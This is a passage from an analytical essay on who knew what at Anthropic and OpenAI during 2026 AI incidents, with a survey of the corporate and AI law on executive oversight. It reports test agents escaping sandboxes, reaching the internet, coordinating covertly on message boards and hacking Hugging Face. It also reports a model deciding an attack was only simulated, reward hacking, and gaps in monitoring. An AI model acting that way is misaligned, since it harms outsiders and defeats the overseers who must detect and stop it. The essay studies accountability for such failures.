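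Another person who may have made the decision to hide the restriction is Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs. On launch day she told Fortune that the company knew it would block some harmless requests, but wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could". Anthropic later gave much the same reason for hiding the restriction. But Penn was talking about the safeguards in general, and Goldman's article doesn't connect her with the decision to hide one of them.

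No published source shows what Dario Amodei knew. According to the card, the worry about helping other developers goes back to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Under the company's rules, such reports go to the chief executive for approval, so he had probably seen the concern behind the restriction. Fable 5 was also one of Anthropic's most important launches and came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public, so it would be surprising if he had not known that the model would limit help to competitors. It is much harder to guess whether anyone told him that the limit would be secret. Staff could have treated secrecy as an engineering detail, a way to avoid false positives, and decided on it without him.

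Anthropic's statements use "we" throughout, so they don't show who made the decision. "We went with invisible safeguards" could describe a decision by Amodei, by Penn, by the Responsible Scaling Officer, or by a few engineers whose plan nobody above them questioned. The phrase "wrong tradeoff" does show that someone compared secrecy with the alternative. But each person in the group may have supported the restriction for a different reason, and it isn't clear from "we" whose reason or authority prevailed. As with OpenAI's "we decided to launch the model", Anthropic accepts blame as a company without identifying anyone responsible.

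Lambert blamed "the Anthropic leadership" and its narrow view of AI. He may be right, but he was inferring this from the policy.

### Amodei's reply to a critic

Four months later, Amodei did speak for himself about different mistakes. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had written. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, was unhappy with the company's response and posted a list of nine things that made him doubt it. Amodei answered at length on X on October 21 (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*).

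Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised the exchange and reproduced the reply. Amodei sorted Calvin's list roughly as follows:

- He called four items ordinary business: a team designing chips, computing deals worth $500 billion, Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy spending on speeding up AI research.
- He defended two as necessary for flexibility: the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate, weaker compliance framework.
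- He agreed that Anthropic could have handled three better, and took responsibility for them: a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill.

He also gave his own list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer, including withholding Mythos-class models from general release between February and June. He wrote that he was proud of the company's record. Mowshowitz welcomed the reply and took him to think that a company should accept some mistakes.

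Calvin's list didn't include the Fable 5 restriction, so Amodei's reply can't be read as an admission about it. The reply is more useful as an example of what a chief executive can leave out when accepting responsibility. Amodei conceded that some of Calvin's examples "were mistakes by Anthropic", but neither summary of his reply includes an explanation of who made them or whether he had approved them.

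In December, Amodei said that he had not read the text of the draft bill and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. In October, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, had described the work as much more routine. He said the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language because federal policymakers wanted to see what those ideas would look like as a bill (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

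Amodei had taken responsibility for a document he hadn't read. That was honourable, but it shows why such a statement shouldn't be treated as evidence of knowledge. By Thompson's standard, not having read the document is a weak excuse, because Anthropic was lobbying on Amodei's own subject and he had at least some reason to ask for the text.

### Trying to reach Amodei on June 12

Two days after Anthropic gave way on the invisible restriction, Fable 5 had a much more serious problem. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the White House about it on Thursday, June 11. Senior officials tried to reach Amodei on Friday, and the two sides disagree about what happened next.

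| | Administration officials | Anthropic's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First contact | Officials spoke with the company for hours early on Friday, trying to get it to withdraw the model. | The government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes, with no details of the threat. |
| Amodei's absence | Someone told them he was at a wellness retreat. | "This is absolutely false." |
| The delay | They could not reach him at first. | They first asked for him around noon, and he was on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes. |

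The first row comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, and the others from *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a copy of a Politico report. Apart from the company's denial, nearly everything in these rows comes from anonymous sources. The officials had reason to make Amodei look careless, since Anthropic had been feuding with the administration for months, and Anthropic had reason to protect him. According to The AI Daily Brief, Ashlee Vance, a reporter who was at Anthropic's headquarters that day, also said Amodei was not at a retreat.

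Both sides could be sincere about the retreat. The officials reported what they had heard, and somebody may have given them a wrong or garbled explanation. Nobody has said publicly who explained it to them.

According to Anthropic's timeline, Amodei joined at about 1:15 p.m., when 15 of the 90 minutes had passed. He then took part in three calls with about half a dozen officials. The AI Daily Brief reports that he asked for more time and information, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also called him, at President Trump's direction, to insist on a quick solution, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The government imposed export controls at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

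The delay probably didn't change the outcome, because Anthropic still resisted once Amodei was on the phone. Anthropic had offered other senior leaders in his place, but no published account names them or says whether they could have withdrawn the model. Unless they had that authority, Anthropic went for over an hour with nobody available to decide about its most important product. If they did have it, the officials didn't need to wait for Amodei, although they may have wanted the chief executive's personal word.

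Giving a deputy that power has its own risks. Withdrawing Fable 5 would have cut off its users because of a threat that, by Anthropic's account, the government had not explained. The company considered the jailbreak simple and possible with other models. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion. Besides the authority to act, a deputy would have needed the report and someone who could interpret it.

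Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak promptly after finding it, before the matter reached Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Some of Anthropic's staff therefore probably knew about it before the officials started looking for Amodei. A jailbreak report days after a launch is fairly routine, and whoever received this one could reasonably have left it to the security team. None of these accounts says whether anyone had told Amodei before the White House called.

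## Warnings that did not reach the leaders before OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, 2026

OpenAI has disclosed much more about its own security failure that summer than Anthropic has about the Fable 5 jailbreak, including when OpenAI's staff first noticed something wrong. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running as agents, copies that each work through a task alone, and no one had told them to attack anybody. More than six weeks earlier, some OpenAI staff had seen agents sending unauthorised messages and getting onto the internet.

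### Who knew what, from May to July

The dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26 and its shorter accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Who knew | What they knew | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | Nothing that it has described |
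| June 27 | On-call response staff | Suspicious network activity came from a hacking test whose agents were leaving each other messages on a shared server | Let the test continue, on the staff's advice |
| July 5–6 | Incident responders and the leaders in charge of the response | Someone had gained administrator-level control of the same server. The leaders did not know about the message board or see why it mattered | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and closed the known holes |
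| July 7–13 | Nobody, by OpenAI's account | | Resumed the tests on July 7. Agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13 |
| July 17 | Staff who had learned of Hugging Face's announcement the day before | An attacker had got into Hugging Face | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Security staff | An alert led back to the hacking test, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face | Began stopping the test |
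| July 20 | Security staff | OpenAI's own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face, blocked the test, and went public the next day |

OpenAI identifies these people only by their jobs. The leaders who did not know about the message board on July 5 were the ones responsible for detecting and handling security incidents. This does not show whether Altman or anyone in charge of research knew. OpenAI's account first mentions executives after staff had worked out the scope of the activity, when teams from across the company began reporting to them regularly.

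### How the message board dropped out of sight

The earliest sighting was in late May, but the eight days after June 27 are harder to explain. On June 27, the on-call staff worked out that agents in the hacking test were using the shared server as a message board. On July 5, OpenAI was dealing with a break-in on the same server, and the leaders of the response did not know that the board existed. The people who answered the June alert were security responders themselves, so distance between researchers and security staff can't explain this. They may have closed the alert as harmless, leaving nobody a reason to look it up in July, but this is a guess. In August, OpenAI said it was still reviewing how its working practices had shaped the response.

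The on-call staff "advised" that stopping the test was not required. Advice normally goes to someone who makes the decision, but OpenAI has not named anyone responsible for this one. One of its later remedies was to clarify who can pause a test, so possibly nobody on duty that day was sure who could.

The leaders acted sensibly in July, given what they knew. Their staff revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and reported the flaw to the company that makes the server's software. Rebuilding the server also happened to clear the message board. The tests resumed on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet in the first minutes of July 8. If the leaders had known that agents had been cooperating and getting online since May, they would have had good reason to keep the tests off until someone could say what the agents might try next.

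The agents soon built another message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that over the next few days about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that even the researchers running the test got no alert.

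OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 because it thought it might itself be a victim. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI therefore connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face partly by exchanging information with the company.

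### Why the sightings may have seemed unimportant

OpenAI says that agents can misbehave in new ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising the problem takes several kinds of specialist. This is plausible for the messages. The agents had set up their first message board with credentials OpenAI had given them, without breaking into anything, so a security engineer looking for intruders might have seen little wrong. A researcher who studies whether models follow instructions might have noticed that agents meant to work alone had found a way to work together. By July 5 the security leaders could see a break-in but not the cooperation behind it. This is close to what Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

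It explains the internet access less well. OpenAI had forbidden that access, and no one needs special training to recognise that an agent is online when it should be offline.

Familiarity with reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way its trainers did not intend, may also have contributed. OpenAI's researchers deal with it constantly, and OpenAI said it had patched the vast majority of the cases it had seen. Researchers who see it that often could easily take a strange new case for a routine one, as NASA's booster engineers did with the damage they found.

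Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*. If he underestimated them, a timely message about agents leaving notes on a server might not have alarmed the executives who received it. Better escalation would have given them the facts, but they would still have needed someone to explain what agents that could cooperate and get online might do next.

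*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the technical report, argues that on several occasions an OpenAI team saw the agents communicating and decided not to interfere, stop the work or tell anyone higher up. OpenAI's account supports part of this for June 27, when staff considered stopping the test and advised against it. For late May, OpenAI has disclosed only that a team saw the activity. The team may have decided to keep it to themselves, told a manager who did nothing, or never thought of it as something to report. A message or ticket from that week would probably show which. The answer affects the remedy, because a rule about what to report helps a team that didn't realise it should, but does little about a manager who ignores reports.

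OpenAI's two documents also describe the early signals differently. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", which means only that one was possible. In the post it published the same day, it wrote "should have", which comes close to admitting fault, and added that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident.

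### The warning that executives did receive

At least one relevant warning did reach top executives. The New York Times reported on September 29 that two employees had emailed them with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no security measures. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the Times article.

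The reporters had seen messages, so the employees almost certainly sent a warning. The only evidence that nothing changed afterwards is the employees' own account. It is unclear whether the "top executives" included Altman.

The employees had correctly pointed to a weakness in the testing, though they had not reported a particular agent or message board. Before the incident, OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack.

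Executives may therefore have been unaware of the sightings in May and June, but some had read a warning that the company was not watching its tests closely enough. After that, they could not reasonably take silence from the testing teams as a sign that all was well. By Thompson's standard, it is much harder for those executives to plead ignorance, because the employees had told them that this kind of failure was likely.

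Their reply may also have discouraged later warnings. An employee who raises a concern and is told about the release date in response learns that delaying a test is unwelcome. This is speculation, since nothing published connects the emails with the team that saw the agents in May, but David Robinson later complained about the same kind of pressure in OpenAI's culture. Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, thought OpenAI should replace its management.

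### OpenAI's new rules for stopping a test

OpenAI promised to change how staff hear about dangerous behaviour and what they may do about it. By late August it had connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a system meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Staff who are paged may end the experiment themselves, and OpenAI expects them to pause it if they cannot confirm within half an hour that the alert is false.

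Under the new rule, the on-call staff would have needed a reason to let the test run, whereas on June 27 they needed a reason to stop it. They could hardly have called the alert false, because they had traced the activity to real agents. But the rule would have applied only if someone had classed the alert as severe, and the alert came from a network security tool rather than a chain-of-thought monitor.

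OpenAI is also adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing plan for safety incidents. The protocol will:

- define which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised cooperation between agents;
- cover what employees notice themselves as well as automatic alerts;
- specify which teams must take part in a response;
- clarify who can stop a test, isolate a system, coordinate notices to outsiders who may be affected, and approve a restart.

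Clear authority over restarts may be the most useful of these. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7 after fixing the flaw it knew about. Someone who had to sign off personally on that decision might have asked for all recent alerts involving the test, which would have included the one from June 27.

Most of these remedies were still plans when OpenAI announced them. It was "developing" the triggers for escalation and said it "will identify" the teams. It did not name the people who would hold the new authority, or say how severe an incident must be before the chief executive or a director is told. OpenAI said its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee were part of the review of its remedies, but that review takes place after the incident.

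OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, probably early enough to stop the test. The new monitors will help most with behaviour that nobody sees. In this case, the on-call staff understood much of what was happening two weeks before the break-in, and the team in late May had seen it more than six weeks before. OpenAI would have gained far more time by acting on what they had noticed.

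Staff still have to feel able to speak up. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face incident. A list of triggers won't reassure any colleagues the dismissals frightened. Many safety staff also had new managers after safety and research merged in July.

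### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had reasoned and cooperated. They did not investigate how the company's staff had responded. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned remedies, and the accuracy of its technical report, which they did not see before publication.

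OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, which excluded the late May sighting. The June 27 alert fell within that period, but virtually all the transcripts the three reviewers read came from July 7 or later, and a transcript of an agent's work would not show what a manager had read. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings, though the reviewers wrote that, apart from cuts they had noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

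The account of who knew what therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI. It is more believable than most company statements because it includes embarrassing admissions. No outsider had published anything about a team seeing the agents in May, so OpenAI could probably have left that out. But OpenAI chose which details to include, and it omitted those that would identify anyone responsible for a decision.

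Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credited OpenAI for inviting outsiders in, but objected that the company had chosen the investigators and decided what they saw. Their complaint about the investigation of the agents is fair, and it applies more strongly to the staff, because no independent investigator has published findings about them.

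In late July, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A shared log might have helped OpenAI's responders find the earlier incidents on July 5. But METR's central questions were about the models' motives and how training had produced them. An inquiry limited to those questions could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face without explaining why somebody let the test continue on June 27.

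### Anthropic's incidents and Casar's letters

Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Dario Amodei on August 10 with questions about three such incidents at Anthropic. The company replied on August 24. In a second letter on September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and set out what the company had told him and what it had left unanswered.

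According to his summary of Anthropic's account, the earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months. The company began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI went public. It examined 141,006 runs and disclosed the incidents before the end of the month. Once staff had a reason to look, they found the evidence in Anthropic's own records in little more than a week.

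In one case, the model Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then decided it was still in a simulation. A person reading that transcript in the spring might well have raised the alarm. Casar concluded that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That seems to describe the reply accurately, though Anthropic might have started a similar review later for another reason.

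OpenAI's staff saw warning signs and didn't get them to the right leaders. From what Anthropic has disclosed, nobody there seems to have noticed any, though this isn't certain. Casar had asked whether anyone at Anthropic, or at Irregular, a security firm connected with the tests, observed anything unusual before July 23, and he wrote that the reply did not address the question. He asked again in September, and also asked whether anyone was responsible for reading the network logs. If somebody at Anthropic or Irregular saw strange traffic in April and did not act on it, Anthropic's failure would be much more like OpenAI's.

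Among the questions that Casar said Anthropic had not fully answered was which internal rules determine when staff must report an incident to the company's leaders, and when the company must tell the government and those affected. Casar is a critic with an interest in portraying the company as evasive, but the question is a good one, because Anthropic's published rules do not answer it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires prompt notice to the board only for substantiated breaches of that policy. A model that attacks an outsider during a test is not obviously a breach by anyone at Anthropic, so employees could follow the policy carefully and still be unsure whether to tell Amodei.

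Anthropic had agreed to investigate further and to work with METR on an independent review. Casar asked it to publish METR's findings in full, with a complete timeline, and to answer his original questions by September 15. In October, Amodei told Nathan Calvin that Anthropic could have handled its letter to Congress better, presumably referring to the reply of August 24.

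## What the law expects an executive to know

An executive who honestly did not know about a harmful decision has a good defence against most legal claims against individuals, but almost no defence against a few. No court has ruled, in the disputes described so far, on whether an AI company's chief executive was personally liable for a product decision. The closest guidance comes from cases in other industries, which concerned ice cream, aircraft and rats in a warehouse.

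| Legal rule | Does honest ignorance excuse the executive? | Does it cover AI products? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty of oversight, in Delaware company law | Usually, unless the executive made no real attempt to stay informed | Yes, at Delaware companies, though some risks count for more than others |
| Wilful blindness | Yes, but deliberately avoiding the truth counts as knowing it | Yes, wherever a law punishes knowing conduct |
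| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | No, if the executive had the power to prevent the violation | Rarely, mainly when the product is a medical device |

### The duty of oversight

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their directors and officers owe a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up reporting systems and respond to warning signs. Shareholders enforce this duty by suing on the company's behalf to recover money it has lost, so the duty offers no remedy to someone harmed by a chatbot.

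The duty is usually called Caremark, after a health care company that paid about $250 million after federal prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. In 1996, Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement of the shareholders' lawsuit and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system. He added that only a sustained or systematic failure would make them liable, and that this was possibly the hardest theory in company law for a plaintiff to win on. Later courts turned his opinion into a two-part test. According to the National Law Review, directors must have reporting systems or controls and must monitor them well enough to deal with red flags.

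For two decades, hardly anyone won a lawsuit accusing directors of failing to monitor their company. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived one against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries. The company made only ice cream, and listeria in its products had killed three people. Managers had seen worrying test results for years, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and its minutes did not mention the results. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor what is "mission critical" to the company.

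In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim to proceed against Boeing's directors, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and after the first crash it was slow to treat the problem as a safety issue rather than a publicity issue. Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the claim. At both companies, the directors' ignorance was the main evidence against them, because they had never arranged to be told about the danger most likely to kill their customers.

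Those cases were about directors. According to Goodwin (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) was the first Delaware decision to hold expressly that officers owe the duty too. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the head of personnel at McDonald's, for ignoring widespread sexual harassment and allegedly taking part in it. The judge reasoned that a board depends on the officers who run the company from day to day, so officers must try to get the information that directors need. An officer's duty ordinarily covers his or her own area, which for a chief executive is the whole company. A bad enough warning sign may also oblige an officer to speak up about someone else's area.

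### Why these claims rarely succeed

To prove a breach of the duty, a plaintiff has to show bad faith, which roughly means that the executive knew he or she was neglecting the job. Carelessness is not enough, so Altman's admission that he should have known about the exit terms would fall far short of making him liable in Delaware.

In March 2023, the same judge dismissed the claim that McDonald's directors had ignored warnings. He wrote that directors cannot act loyally if they "consciously ignore evidence" of harm to the company, as The D&O Diary (2023) quotes him. But these directors had responded to the warnings, and the shareholders had not alleged enough to suggest bad faith, JD Supra reported. That ruling later led him to dismiss the case against Fairhurst too. The claim belonged to the company, so the shareholders had to show that the board could not fairly decide whether to pursue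 it, which they had failed to do, according to Duane Morris (2023).

Shareholders must also set out specific facts before they can question witnesses, and they usually get those facts by inspecting company records. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed their right to inspect records, largely to formal papers such as board minutes and presentations. This made it harder to get the emails and chat messages most likely to show what a chief executive knew.

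It is also uncertain which risks count for an AI company. Delaware judges are most willing to find a breach when directors tolerated illegal conduct, and much less willing when a business risk turned out badly. The software company SolarWinds suffered a huge hack in 2020, after the responsible committee had gone more than two years without reporting to the board on cybersecurity. A judge called this oversight subpar but dismissed the claim against the directors because they had not acted in bad faith or let the company break the law. On that reasoning, a claim over the ChatGPT update that flattered users would probably fail. A claim that directors knew OpenAI was ignoring its own safety framework would be stronger, because California now requires the company to follow it.

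OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, so a plaintiff could hardly argue that it had no oversight system at all. A claim over the Hugging Face incident would have to rest on ignored warnings, such as the two employees' emails about poor monitoring. Executives answered those emails, so their conduct looks more like bad judgement about priorities than conscious neglect. If the warnings never reached the directors, they would have a better defence than the executives who read them.

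### Deliberately not finding out

In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company had bought a rival's deep fryer, copied everything except its appearance, and asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The company said it had not known about the rival's patent, but the US Supreme Court treated its wilful blindness as knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if he believes that a fact is highly likely to be true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it; recklessness or negligence is not enough.

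This was a patent case, but the court took the idea from criminal law, where prosecutors use it for offences that require knowledge. It applies to AI products as it does to any others. If an executive hears that a chatbot is probably producing illegal images of children and orders staff not to search for them, that order could count against the executive almost as much as having seen the images. Merely failing to look would not be enough, so Musk's denial about Grok's images does not meet the test on the published evidence.

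### Guilt without knowledge

American law is much harsher on people who run food and drug companies. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and wrote to him. Park consulted his staff, learned that a vice president was dealing with it, and did nothing more. Inspectors found rodents again the following year. A jury convicted him, the judge fined him $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975).

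Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors need to prove only that an executive had the authority to prevent or promptly correct a violation and did not do so. They do not have to prove that the executive knew about it. Being powerless to prevent the violation is a defense, but simply having delegated the matter is not. Park had received a warning, but the rule also covers executives who had not. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, whose company sold eggs contaminated with salmonella, although the government accepted that it had no proof they knew about the contamination.

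The doctrine covers food, drugs, medical devices and some kinds of pollution. AI software sold for diagnosing or treating illness can be a medical device, so an executive at a company that sells it could be at risk of prosecution. A general chatbot ordinarily is not a medical device, even though many people ask it about their symptoms. If the same rule applied to chatbots, Altman's lack of involvement in a particular update would matter very little, because he clearly had the authority to stop it. Three justices dissented in Park's case, partly because they thought the jury should have been required to find him at least negligent. Their objection would be stronger for AI models, because nobody can yet check a model for every kind of bad behaviour, whereas inspectors know how to check a warehouse for rats.

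### What California requires inside a company

The main American AI safety law in force in late 2026 is California's SB 53, which took effect that January. It imposes duties on companies and leaves them to decide which people will carry them out. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company that has trained a sufficiently large model and has more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must describe how the company:

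- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- sets up "internal governance practices" to make sure all this happens.

The company does not have to name a decision owner or say when the chief executive must hear about a problem. But it may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An honest mistake is not excused if the company had no reasonable basis for what it said.

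SB 53 is more specific about complaints from staff. According to the Labor Code section published by FindLaw, large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report a serious danger or a breach of the law. The person who complained gets monthly updates, and the company must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The quarterly requirement does not apply to an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing, so a chief executive could properly be unaware of a complaint about himself.

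These rules make it harder for leaders to say they were never warned, but the rules have large gaps. They protect employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most staff. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualified and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The reported danger must also involve catastrophic risk, so a tester who thought ChatGPT was flattering people would have had nothing to report under this law. Even a qualifying report could arrive too late, since only two weeks passed between OpenAI's alert of June 27 and the attack on Hugging Face.

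### Europe's code and New York's law

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is much more precise about who should be responsible. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the relevant commitment.

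Under Commitment 8, signatories must define responsibilities for severe risks at every level of the organisation and give the people who hold them enough resources. The code separates four jobs. A board committee or other independent body oversees the process. Executives in charge of research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive supports and monitors them, and someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks whether the system works. A company that divides the jobs this way can presume it has met the measure.

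Under the code, the monitoring executive must not also run research or product development, although the code allows other arrangements if they suit the company. This is awkward for OpenAI, which has merged safety and research, but it may have given the monitoring job to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer. The code's drafters evidently saw the same conflict of interest that critics of the merger complained about. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine companies under these parts of the AI Act, but not the executives who hold the four jobs.

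Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will have to implement, publish and follow safety frameworks, and report safety incidents, Davis Polk wrote. The version that legislators passed in 2025 also required companies to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Later amendments aligned the act with California's law, which has no such requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's financial regulator can still make detailed rules, and it already supervises banks where named people answer for particular risks. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's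 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Enforcement in 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was its first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" and said the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed its judgement about the model.

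Altman knew about the High rating, because he announced it. The more useful questions are who decided that the rating did not trigger the extra safeguards, and whether Altman knew that the decision depended on a disputed reading of the rules. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the wording was unambiguous. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The Hugging Face attack then showed how narrow the law's reporting rules were. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the state said the attack did not qualify, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). California had passed the law to expose failures of escalation at AI companies, but it did not require the most serious known one to be reported.

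The attorney general, Rob Bonta, turned to older laws. His office opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena about a month later, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta announced a lawsuit on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and its caption names OpenAI's foundation and commercial company but no executive. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The state can win without proving whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them, since the unfair competition law generally requires no proof of intent, but the difference is crucial for judging Altman or his deputies.

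Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. These are one side's allegations, and Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that OpenAI had been asked for comment. But if they are accurate, the state still lacks the internal messages that would show who told whom about the message board. OpenAI has also admitted, according to the complaint, to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. After that many incidents, an executive could not plausibly call the next one unforeseeable.

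Four advocacy groups had filed a broader suit days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, but again names no individuals.

On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a ten-count complaint over ChatGPT against several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, personally (PPC Land, 2026). Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* that Uthmeier wants to hold Altman liable for "reckless and wilful" conduct and told reporters that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings. The claims include negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. If Altman made a false statement that he honestly and reasonably believed, he has a good defense to the fraud claim. That belief would help him less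 against the negligence claim, because he could be liable for failing to find out the truth. To succeed, Florida will probably need to show which warnings reached him.

### Attaching duties to named people

British banking law deals directly with the excuse of ignorance. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming not to know or by hiding behind collective decisions. Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required banks to get regulators' approval for the people in their most important jobs. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job. This standard is close to Thompson's and much stricter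 than Delaware's.

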